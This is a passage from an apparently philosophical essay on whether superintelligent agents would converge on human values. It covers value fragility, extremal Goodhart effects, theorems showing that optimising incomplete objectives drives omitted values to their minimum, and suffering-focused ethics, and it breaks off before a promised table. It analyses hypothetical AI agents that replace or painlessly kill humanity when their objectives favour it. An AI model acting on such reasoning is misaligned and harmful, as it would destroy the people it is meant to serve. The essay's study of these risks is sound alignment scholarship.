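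Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with an imaginary choice. Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique material and realises he could use it for an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David*. Cohen would keep *David*. Someone who happily made the exchange would be treating the statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen did allow that it may be right to go ahead if the replacement is good enough, though we should still regret what we have lost.

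A purely impartial core could permit an exchange like this for all of humanity. Let W be the total wellbeing that humans and their descendants would have, and suppose that new minds using the same resources would have W(1 + e). An agent whose only principle is to maximise total wellbeing will replace humanity whenever eW exceeds K, the wellbeing lost in the changeover. If the agent kills everyone painlessly and without warning, K is close to zero, so a 0.1 per cent improvement could be enough. As Nebel notes, classical utilitarians already accept that morality can require ending a worthwhile life to create a new one.

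A core that only forbade suffering would permit the exchange without requiring it. Adding a ban on killing would rule out the painless massacre, but not a slower replacement in which humans had fewer and fewer children and new minds took over their resources.

Cohen's bias raises the threshold for replacing humanity. If b is the strength of the bias, the agent replaces us only when eW is greater than K + bW. With b at 0.5, the new population would have to be at least 50% better. That might not protect us for long, because if a superintelligence could run a thousand happy digital minds on the resources that keep one human alive, e would be far larger than any moderate bias. Humans would be safer if the agent had plenty of matter elsewhere and saw no need to use ours.

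Whether a superintelligence would have any such bias depends on what justifies it. Nebel contrasts Cohen's view with that of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that our reasons to preserve valuable things depend on our valuing them. If Scheffler is right, a superintelligence with no attachment to humanity has no such reason to preserve it. On Cohen's view, the reason comes from the value of the thing itself, so it would apply to any agent. But Nebel doubts that Cohen's view is right in general, because nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available.

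Nebel's alternative is the most promising for humans. If a person is worth caring about for her own sake, others have reason to preserve her because living on is good for her. Creating someone else doesn't make up for her death, because the new person would not have been worse off if never created. The argument doesn't depend on any special relationship, so an impartial agent could accept it. But the agents would have to agree that individuals matter, and not only their wellbeing, which is a substantial addition to a thin core. The argument also gives them no reason to ensure there are future generations, unless humanity as a whole is worth caring about for its own sake. Nebel is inclined to say this of ecosystems and friendships, so he might say it of humanity too.

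Counting a thing's history as part of its value could also give an agent a reason to protect humanity. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that this lets consequentialists explain many of Cohen's examples. A new species, however happy, would lack humanity's history, such as having built the pyramids. But this reason would only move a superintelligence that thought human history mattered, and a large enough improvement could still outweigh it.

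Cohen was attached even to humanity's faults. Pugh and colleagues quote him as saying that he would not want genetic engineering to remove all of our bad features, partly because they help make us the creatures "we personally cherish". A superintelligence would probably remove envy, for example, because of the misery it causes.

### Bees with a conscience

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including parental affection, would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. Sympathy would lead it to help its companions. Memory would make it regret neglecting them to satisfy a passing desire such as hunger. Language would let the group express how members ought to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

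This argument supports moral convergence only on having a conscience, and Darwin did not expect every such animal to have the same one. He thought that if humans lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered in a later edition that human societies had often controlled theirs by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bees' solution would be milder. Sidgwick could reply that many societies have since given up infanticide. But even if he is right, the bee has only reached something like a thin core. It has stopped killing its brothers, perhaps by arranging for fewer of them to hatch, but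 this gives it no reason to want marriage or fatherhood.

A superintelligence might be morally further from us than the bee, since Darwin's argument starts from social instincts and a superintelligence might not have any.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses the evolutionary point to argue against moral realism. She lists judgements that people make in most times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. Ancestors with tendencies like these left more descendants. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' cubs, and the females might not hold it against them. Street allows that reflection can lead us to reject such tendencies, but she claims that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered values would have been too.

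Realists need to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, evolution pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat, and arriving at the truth would be an astonishing coincidence. Street argues that careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can only test some of our values against others, and evolution influenced them all.

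The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that believing you should look after your children makes you do so, which helps your genes to spread whether or not the belief is true. A reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove works in much the same way. She concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements.

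If Street is right, superintelligences that start with different values have no particular reason to end up with ours, however well they reason. But her argument also covers the badness of pain, so it counts against agreement on the thin core as much as agreement on parental love. Someone who expects agents to agree about suffering but not about families needs a reason to treat the two differently.

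Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, report one possible reason why rational argument might not reach some human values. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoistic values but not for impartial concern for everyone's good. This is plausible up to a point, since natural selection would rarely reward an animal for caring equally about all strangers. On their view, reason can lead to impartial concern, so a superintelligence could reach it too. But a shared moral core reached this way might be the impartial kind that permits replacing humanity.

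Such arguments could also weaken human values that an AI had already learned. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from our tribal instincts. The AI might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They think this could be a mistake, and they stress that philosophers disagree sharply about all such arguments.

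### Why an efficient explorer stops

Romantic love, play and humour may depend on facts about human bodies and history. Love may have helped couples cooperate while they raised helpless children, but an agent that reproduced by copying itself would not need that cooperation. Young mammals practise skills by playing, but a machine could practise without enjoying it. Humour is harder to predict because there is no settled explanation for why humans have it.

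Almost any agent has a use for something like boredom, because it needs to explore. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better ways to prove theorems or make crystals. But exploring is useful only while the agent can expect to find something sufficiently better than what it has.

Suppose that on each turn an agent can either repeat the best experience it has found, worth m, or try a new one. The value of a new experience is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it is 0.5 on average. Once m is above 0.5, trying something new has an expected cost of m − 0.5 on that turn. The new experience beats the old one with probability 1 − m, and when it does, it is better by (1 − m)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − m)²/2, and the agent can enjoy it on all n turns that remain. It should explore only while

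n(1 − m)²/2 > m − 0.5.

With a million turns left, the agent stops exploring when it finds an experience worth about 0.999. This takes about a thousand tries on average, and the agent then repeats that experience roughly 999,000 times. With a trillion turns, it explores for about a million of them. The share of turns the agent spends on anything new shrinks as the future gets longer.

Few people would want to live like this. Someone who has seen the best film ever made doesn't want to watch it every night for the rest of her life. Part of the reason is that it becomes less enjoyable, which lowers m and makes it efficient to look for another film. But a superintelligence could design minds that enjoyed the thousandth viewing as much as the first, and many of us would still think that those minds were missing something. We want some novelty for its own sake. (People vary in this, of course,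 and some happily play the same card game for decades.)

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky answered the objection that boredom must be universal because it is useful. He argued that evolution turned things that were useful for reproduction into emotions that no longer depend on that usefulness. An agent without that history would explore only while exploring served its goals. Usefulness alone therefore wouldn't preserve boredom, though how much value a future would lose without it is a separate question.

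### Do adaptive minds need many values?

The calculation assumes that the world doesn't change. If the best option can get worse, or a rival might discover a better one, the agent has to keep looking. A defender of convergence can therefore say that any mind able to cope with a changing universe will stay curious and will need several values that limit one another.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues in detail for the second half of this claim. Living things rely on many partly independent signals, such as pain, fear, curiosity and attachment, which stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The signals often conflict, which helps the animal adapt. For example, the crack of a twig can make fear override hunger at once. An agent with one overriding goal would have to examine far too many possible plans. Even a chess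 game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Values pick out the few possibilities that deserve attention.

No agent can examine every plan, but chess shows that an agent doesn't need many final goals to choose which ones to examine. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, with only the results of the games as its reward. It learned which positions deserved attention without acquiring any final goal besides winning. Real life is much messier than chess, so an agent may need many more rules of thumb to deal with it, but these could still all serve one final goal.

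Even if adaptive minds did need several final goals, the argument would still have to show that those goals would resemble ours, since lions and bees also have many competing drives. It would also have to show that the agent wants variety in what it makes as well as in how it makes it. A crystal-maker in a dangerous universe might keep inventing new mining methods and defences and still make the same crystal every time.

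Superintelligences descended from language models might inherit a taste for novelty and jokes along with our moral rules, though this wouldn't show that intelligence in general requires either. But *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also holds that language models' preferences are all acquired, with no inherent drive behind them. If so, it is unclear how firmly such a superintelligence would hold to them while rebuilding itself.

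### Human values as examples of general goods

Someone could also argue that values that seem peculiar to humans are examples of goods that any careful reasoner could recognise. Romantic love might be our version of deep understanding between conscious beings, and play might be our version of using one's abilities freely. Boredom might reflect the fact that a world with many kinds of good things is better than one with a single kind. An alien who had never fallen in love could understand why love is valuable, much as someone who dislikes opera can see that it is a serious art.

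This argument is more convincing for some values than for others. Variety seems a plausible general good, but the pleasures of flirting do not. The argument also needs an account of how a mind without the relevant feelings would discover each good, which Street's objection to Parfit makes difficult to give. A person who dislikes opera usually enjoys some other music and can reason from that, but a superintelligence may have no comparable experience to start from.

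For the argument to succeed, superintelligences that recognise a general good must also create forms of it that humans would value. For example, two minds might understand each other most deeply by merging, but they could then no longer love each other as separate beings. An agent that valued variety could fill a galaxy with a billion kinds of crystal, but humans might see little value in that.

An agent can be right that something is good in general, such as pleasure, and still overlook the particular forms of it that humans value. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure while becoming better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He suggests that we could reasonably regret this even if they felt better overall, because we care about the particular ways humans can feel good. An agent that had learned only that pleasure is good would see the change as an improvement.

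## How much value is lost when part of it is missing

Superintelligences that agreed only on a thin moral core might never come to care about novelty, romantic love or beauty. If the things people value are independent of one another, losing one leaves the rest intact, but if they are interdependent, losing one could ruin the others too.

Yudkowsky argued for something like the second view in *Value is Fragile*. He imagined three minds, each with nearly all of human morality but one part missing. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single experience for ever. Another places no value on experience, so nobody enjoys its discoveries. The third knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend when it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky concluded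 that losing a single value can make the whole future worthless, though he added that this isn't true of every value. People often compare this to dialling a phone number, where one wrong digit gets you a stranger rather than somebody very similar to your friend.

The three cases aren't equally convincing. Most people would agree that a universe without consciousness contains little or nothing of value. Endless repetition of one blissful experience seems a terrible waste, but it is harder to believe that it is worth nothing. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says some of his friends hold moral views on which repetition or simulated experience would be fine.

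Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that each of these minds lacks one value entirely and has all the others exactly right. A mind that learned human values from examples might get all of them slightly wrong. It might want a bit less novelty than we do, for instance, and its future could still be very good. Yudkowsky has claimed elsewhere that value also falls off quickly under small changes like these, but the three cases don't show that.

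Grace's objection seems right against the general claim that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. It is much less reassuring about the thin core, because the agents in that scenario lack most of the values entirely.

### Multiplying and averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the idea of dependence precise by treating the value of a future as the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A single score near 0 then brings the whole value near 0, however high the other scores are. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02.

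If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of factors. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only about one in 1,300 scores above 0.5.

To add a thin core to this model, suppose the agents' agreement guarantees a perfect score on k of the N factors and leaves the others to chance. The expected value becomes 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁾. If a future's value were instead the average of its scores, the expected value would be (N + k)/2N.

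| Factors the core guarantees, out of five | Expected value if scores multiply | Expected value if scores average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

When scores multiply, each guaranteed factor doubles the expected value. The first adds only 0.03 and the last adds 0.5, so agents would have to agree on nearly everything before their agreement added much value. When scores average, a core that guarantees one factor adds little, raising the expected value from 0.5 with no agreement to 0.6.

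Both columns overstate the value of futures shaped by agents like the crystal-maker. An agent that doesn't care about freedom or diversity won't leave them to chance if they use up matter it could turn into crystals. If the four other factors all score 0, multiplying the scores gives the future a value of 0, and averaging them gives 0.2.

In other ways, the product model's estimates are too low. The factors may not be independent, because a society that gets one thing right is probably more likely to get others right. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the chance of scoring above 0.5 rises to about 13 per cent. Some factors may also have a minimum above zero. If a lack of variety could at most halve the value of a future, the score for variety would never fall below 0.5. Five factors like that would give an expected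 value of 0.24.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with examples from individual lives. Someone with severe depression may have money, good friends and interesting work, and still have a far worse life than someone with the same advantages and no depression. That is fair, but depression does so much damage partly because it stops people from enjoying everything else. A person with no ear for music also misses something, but the rest of her life can be just as good. Probably a few human values, most clearly consciousness, multiply the others, while many simply add to the total.

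No factor in the product model can be negative, so the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of a shared moral core that opposes suffering, which is that it would help prevent such futures.

### What an optimiser does with values it ignores

An older model explains why neglected values may do worse than chance. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) described a robot working for a human who cares about several attributes of the world, only some of which are included in the robot's objective. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level.

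To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute it does care about. It would prefer the result, so the earlier state can't have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community, but they give the system an objective based on only two of these. In the simulation, total value rose at first, then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective included.

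A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push total value below any level we name. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any standard we choose. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth shows how much depends on the second condition. In his example, only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Total value is x + y, which is highest at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that cares only about happiness ends up with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. This is worse than a world that starts with 3 of each, but better than one that starts with 2 of each, because beauty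 can fall only to zero.

Even with no beauty, the world keeps almost two-thirds of the value it could have had (4.25 / 6.64 = 0.64). If value were x multiplied by y, the world would keep none. By the first theorem, omitted values go to their minimum, but how much value is lost depends on how low that minimum is and on how the values combine.

Neth also objects that the second theorem's conditions rule out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two weaker conditions. The first is that the best possible world needs more than the minimum of at least one omitted value, in which case optimising without those values will miss the best world. The second is that today's world has more than the minimum of some omitted value and any world with the minimum would be worse than today's, in which case optimising will eventually leave us worse off than we are now. Both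 seem true of human values. But a future could meet either condition and still be mostly great, because the conditions only compare it with the best world or with today's and don't measure how much value is lost.

In this model, the thin core raises the minimum for a few attributes. A ban on causing suffering limits how bad suffering can get, however many crystals more suffering would produce. Attributes that the core leaves out still fall to their minimum if they compete with crystals for matter. A good is safer if the agent produces it anyway while pursuing its goal. A theorem-prover, for example, will produce plenty of knowledge, though perhaps no conscious being will have it.

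Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the problem disappears if the robot leaves all the omitted attributes unchanged, because any gain in its objective is then a real gain. A moral core that required agents to leave existing things alone could similarly protect a good deal on Earth, but it would not bring friendship or music to distant galaxies, where neither exists yet.

### Later results on imperfect goals

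A goal can go wrong by treating a means as an end, as well as by omitting values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose objective gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. Reaching the real goal takes the agent away from that reward for a long time, so it gets more reward by staying with the means forever. People value wealth and many kinds of knowledge largely as means, so agents that came to agree on these as ends might make the same mistake.

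*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies agents that care about everything humans care about but weigh it differently. In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant and wants both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. Depending on how it trades these off, it may buy cheaper and cheaper ingredients until satisfaction is as low as it can get. The agent will always end up at a point where getting more of one thing it values means getting less of another. If any such point is terrible by human standards, some set of trade-offs will lead the agent to it.

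This theorem shows that a terrible result is possible, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely one is. In Neth's example, an agent that cares about beauty but gives happiness ten times as much weight will choose about 4.18 units of happiness and 0.86 of beauty. That keeps 76 per cent of the best possible value if the two are added together, and about a third if they are multiplied. So a large disagreement about weights can be fairly harmless, at least where each extra unit of a good takes more to produce than the last.

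In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a goal must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. It is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choice proves unreachable. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. With less information, the agent does worse than one that acts at random, because the random agent lacks the skill to do much harm.

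Their main theorem assumes that you can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is clearly false of human values, since anyone who knows we dislike torture in one city can guess that we dislike it in the next. They also consider a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argue that the amount of information would still be impractically large. Both versions cover only goals about outcomes. A core of prohibitions restricts actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to the core itself, but it could apply to the goals that agents pursue while obeying those prohibitions.

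### When two measures come apart

Most of these results are versions of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the version that matters most here, extremal Goodhart, two measures that agree well across ordinary cases can disagree completely at the extremes, and a powerful optimiser looks for extremes.

For example, a theorem-prover with modest powers might be very good for people. It would need universities, reliable electricity and healthy mathematicians, so the number of theorems and the quality of human life would rise together. Once it could build better mathematicians out of raw matter, it would no longer need the universities or the people.

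Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stations, then split and finish at opposite ends of the map.

As Carlsmith states the argument, an extreme optimiser searches such a large space that a slightly wrong measure of value no longer correlates with the right one. The arrangement of matter that scores highest on the wrong measure is then no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random, and random arrangements are worth roughly nothing. He doesn't consider this airtight. The argument still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise grants that optimising an imperfect measure doesn't always do harm.

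Choosing by the wrong measure can lose little value if it stays closely correlated with the right one. Suppose that scores on the two measures follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9 all the way to the extremes. The best of a billion options on the wrong measure will be about 6 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and, on average, about 5.4 above the mean on the right one. The best option on the right measure would also be about 6 above, so choosing by the wrong measure loses only a tenth of the possible gain. But suppose that one option in a million gets an enormous score on the wrong measure for reasons unrelated to value. A person comparing a hundred options will almost certainly not encounter one, while an optimiser that searches a billion will find about a thousand and choose the highest-scoring among them.

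### Does the optimisation have to be extreme?

Carlsmith lists intense optimisation as one of the fragility argument's assumptions that could be questioned. The argument depends on this assumption more when the values being compared are similar. Someone who wants to raise total happiness and someone who wants to raise average happiness would build the same hospitals, and they would want different worlds only if they took their goals to great extremes. But a crystal-maker would spend its time on crystals even if it optimised only mildly. The agents in the scenario share only a thin core of values, so many of them would probably be more like the crystal-maker.

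For agents whose goals are closer to ours, restraint could help a great deal. Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent with a flawed goal can still improve on the status quo if something limits how hard it pursues that goal. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of plans instead of always taking the best one. But superintelligences competing for galaxies may not accept such limits, because a rival without them would have an advantage.

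Agents might also have several goals, only some of which need a lot of resources. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people's selfish desires will "saturate", so that once they have enough for themselves and their families, they will turn to larger concerns. He asks whether an AI's values could saturate too. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of what it wants from a single planet, where it enjoys studying and talking to humans, and the last 1 per cent from filling space with crystals. It has a strong reason to keep the planet in good condition. Its only reason to use other galaxies is the crystals, and although that reason is weak, the agent will fill those galaxies with crystals unless something stops it.

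How good its future would be depends on whether a single happy planet is enough.

### Views on which a good future is still a long way from the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people, which is a good test of how much value is lost when something valuable is missing. They call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts very few.

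Linear views are fussy. On these views, doubling the resources that a civilisation uses well doubles the value it creates. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, which contain about 10²² stars. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which they treat as confined to our solar system, would achieve about one part in 10²², even if it used its star as well as possible.

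Partial moral agreement among superintelligences probably wouldn't secure a good future, because some uses of matter may be far more valuable than others. Wealth and city sizes have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the same of value per unit of resources. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next.

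This is weak evidence about what superintelligences could make from a galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the two writers exaggerated, and the remembered intensity of an experience doesn't measure value per tonne of matter. But human brains are all very similar, so it would be surprising if they could support the best experiences physically possible. If the best use of matter were a thousand times as valuable as ordinary happy lives, a universe full of ordinary happy people would score 0.001.

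On bounded views, value has an upper limit, and adding more good things matters less and less as a future gets closer to it. Such a view makes great futures easy to reach only if it sets a fairly low limit on the value our own civilisation adds. If the limit instead applies to the value of the whole universe, including everything aliens do in places we will never reach, humanity's contribution is a tiny stretch of the curve relating good things to value. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny stretch, so in practice the view is linear.

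Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Let one unit of good be the amount in common-sense utopia, and one unit of bad an equal amount of misery. Suppose that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), so that common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and the value approaches 1 as x grows. If the view counts goods and bads separately, a future with g units of good and b units of bad is worth g/(1 + g) − b/(1 + b). If it counts them jointly, it first subtracts b from g and then applies the formula to the result.

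The table applies these formulas to four futures. In the linear column, the best use of matter is a thousand times as valuable as ordinary happy lives.

| Future | Linear view | Bounded view, goods and bads separate | Bounded view, goods and bads joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals everywhere and nobody conscious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia around one star, nothing elsewhere | About 10⁻²⁵ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
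| Common-sense utopia around every star | 0.001 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| The same, but with misery around nine of the 10²² stars | 0.001 | 0.1 | Almost 1 |

On the separate view, nine miserable star systems remove nine-tenths of the value of a universe otherwise full of happy people. One would bring its value just below 0.5, so misery in one part in 10²² of the universe can prevent a mostly-great future. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent. They also doubt there is any limit to how bad a future can get, and without one, larger amounts of misery would push the value far below zero.

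A core against suffering would achieve most on the separate view, which makes the good part easy and the absence of bads essential. But the core would have to work almost perfectly. If it forbade only gratuitous suffering and the crystal-maker still found pain useful in a few factories, the future could lose most of its value. Injustice and early death may also count as bads, and either could do the same damage on the scale of a few star systems.

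### The case for being easily satisfied

Only the joint view is easygoing about both size and flaws, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it faces serious problems. On this view, a universe in which millions of galaxies of misery exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of happiness is no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. It is hard to believe so small a change could matter so much. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the view may also imply that extinction is preferable, because a small chance of a vast hell outweighs a large chance of a good future whose value is capped at a low level.

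Linear views also have implausible results. They imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Nearly everybody would reject that gamble, and many would say it is the worse prospect, even setting aside whether anyone has the right to take it. This is the best reason to hold an easygoing view, since we can reasonably doubt a theory on which the happiness of a hundred billion free people is worth practically nothing compared with what might have been.

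Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that our intuitions about utopia may be unreliable, much as our hopes for our own lives are. People expect to be satisfied once they get a certain job or house, then get it and want more. Inhabitants of common-sense utopia might similarly see how much better things could be. But people also get used to good things and stop noticing them, so their later dissatisfaction could be the mistake.

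Someone who can't decide between the views might try averaging their scores. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. If all three views are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great.

They don't accept this result, because the calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. This way of averaging implies that the discovery should have made the unbounded view count for less than a billionth of what it did before, but if anything the discovery raised the stakes. They prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, and common-sense utopia does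 worse under those methods. They admit that comparing stakes across moral theories is very difficult and that plausible methods disagree.

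## If preventing suffering matters most

A universe of crystals scores about 0 on the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, because nobody in it is happy. But some philosophers think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or even that it is all that matters. If they are right, a future without love or music may lack very little, and agreement among superintelligences to prevent suffering could secure almost everything of value. The badness of suffering is also the moral truth that people most often expect every intelligent mind to discover.

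### Could any mind learn that pain is bad?

There is no obvious way to check most moral claims. Pain seems to be an exception, since a person in agony doesn't have to work out that it is bad. *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008) builds a theory of ethics on this. Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, argued that pain, sadness and all other negative experiences share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as badness, and that we get our concept of badness from feeling it. She concluded that such an experience is bad whatever anyone believes about it, and that ignoring anybody's pain would be arbitrary because all pain has the same quality.

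Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He defines the good as what should please every possible being with moral feelings, whether or not it does. By "should" he means that the feeling would be accurate, and he thinks a feeling is accurate when it resembles what it is about, as a good portrait resembles the sitter. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate about pleasure. By the same reasoning, horror is accurate about suffering, and someone who delights in suffering has made a kind of perceptual mistake. Resemblance is a questionable standard, though, since a belief about a fire can be accurate without being hot. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that has no feelings to correct.

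In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce applies a related idea to superintelligence. He argues that a mind that understood everything would have to understand every possible first-person perspective, including what agony is like for those in it. He regards a paperclip maximiser as a narrow intelligence that lacks this understanding. But he also conjectures that ordinary digital computers will never be conscious in any significant way, because he thinks consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits isn't a mainstream view. If he is right about this, a digital superintelligence could never learn that pain is bad by feeling it, so his argument would give us no reason to expect it to join the agreement.

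An agent might also know exactly what pain is like and not care. Humans imagine agony with brains in which pain already drives behaviour. But a crystal-maker could model a tormented mind in such detail that the model itself suffered, and still choose its actions only by how many crystals they would produce. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, suggests that psychopaths may be somewhat like this, able to predict moral reactions more or less normally but lacking the motivation that other people have internalised.

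Carlsmith criticised the step from feeling to value in a 2022 essay. If the badness of pain is something beyond the feeling, then being directly acquainted with the feeling doesn't explain how we know about the badness. Hewitt avoids this problem by saying the badness is the feeling itself. But then an agent can accept that pain has this quality and still ask why it should do anything about it.

These arguments also establish more than a thin core. If feeling pain shows us that pain is bad, feeling pleasure presumably shows us that pleasure is good, and Hewitt and Sinhababu both end up as hedonists. Superintelligences that fully accepted Hewitt's view would try to create the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, which could mean replacing humanity with happier minds.

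A core about suffering alone requires treating positive and negative feelings differently, as Knutsson (2019) does in *The world destruction argument*. He reports that he has never had an experience he would call positive, and that he mainly felt relief after major accomplishments. Most people would describe their lives differently. Knutsson thinks the disagreement may be about what to call "positive", and he doesn't insist that they are wrong about what they feel.

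### How much more suffering could count

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering. The name comes from R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, who was criticising Popper's proposal that we should aim to minimise avoidable suffering. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes four versions:

- absolute, on which only suffering counts
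- lexical, on which happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh even a pinprick
- lexical threshold, on which happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh
- weak, on which enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more

Lukas Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses the broader term "suffering-focused ethics" for any view that gives special importance to preventing suffering, and notes that most such views also value other things. Magnus Vinding's book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is enduring torture that they could relieve at no risk to themselves. Hardly anything else they could do would seem more important. The example is a convincing case for helping that person, but it doesn't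 show that torture outweighs any amount of happiness.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out a more rigorous argument for the threshold version, without endorsing it. Call a life of extreme torture T, and a life that falls just short of being worth living B. The argument has two main premises:

1. Some number m of T lives is worse than any number of B lives.
2. Adding good lives to the world, however many and however good, makes it worse if enough B lives come with them.

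Now suppose that one T life were no worse than some number k of B lives. Then m T lives would be no worse than m × k B lives, which contradicts premise 1. So a single T life is worse than any number of B lives. By premise 2, some number of B lives outweighs any population of wonderful lives, and one T life is worse than that number of B lives. It follows that one tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones. (The argument also assumes that we can rank all populations consistently, and that people whom a change doesn't affect make no difference to whether it is an improvement.)

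Ord argues in the opposite direction. If suffering runs from agony down to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps, and each level is only finitely many times worse than the next one down, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh the agony. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to accept a sharp break somewhere, for instance a step at which very slightly more intense suffering is infinitely worse.

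Mogensen's premise 1 already contains a break of this kind, so a reader who agrees with Ord should reject it. Rejecting it means accepting that ten billion lives of pure agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Many people find this very hard to believe, and which side a reader takes probably depends on whether they can accept it.

### Five futures in two orders

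The table below assigns made-up amounts of happiness and suffering to five futures. Even the universe of maximal bliss has a little suffering, because something on that scale is likely to go wrong occasionally.

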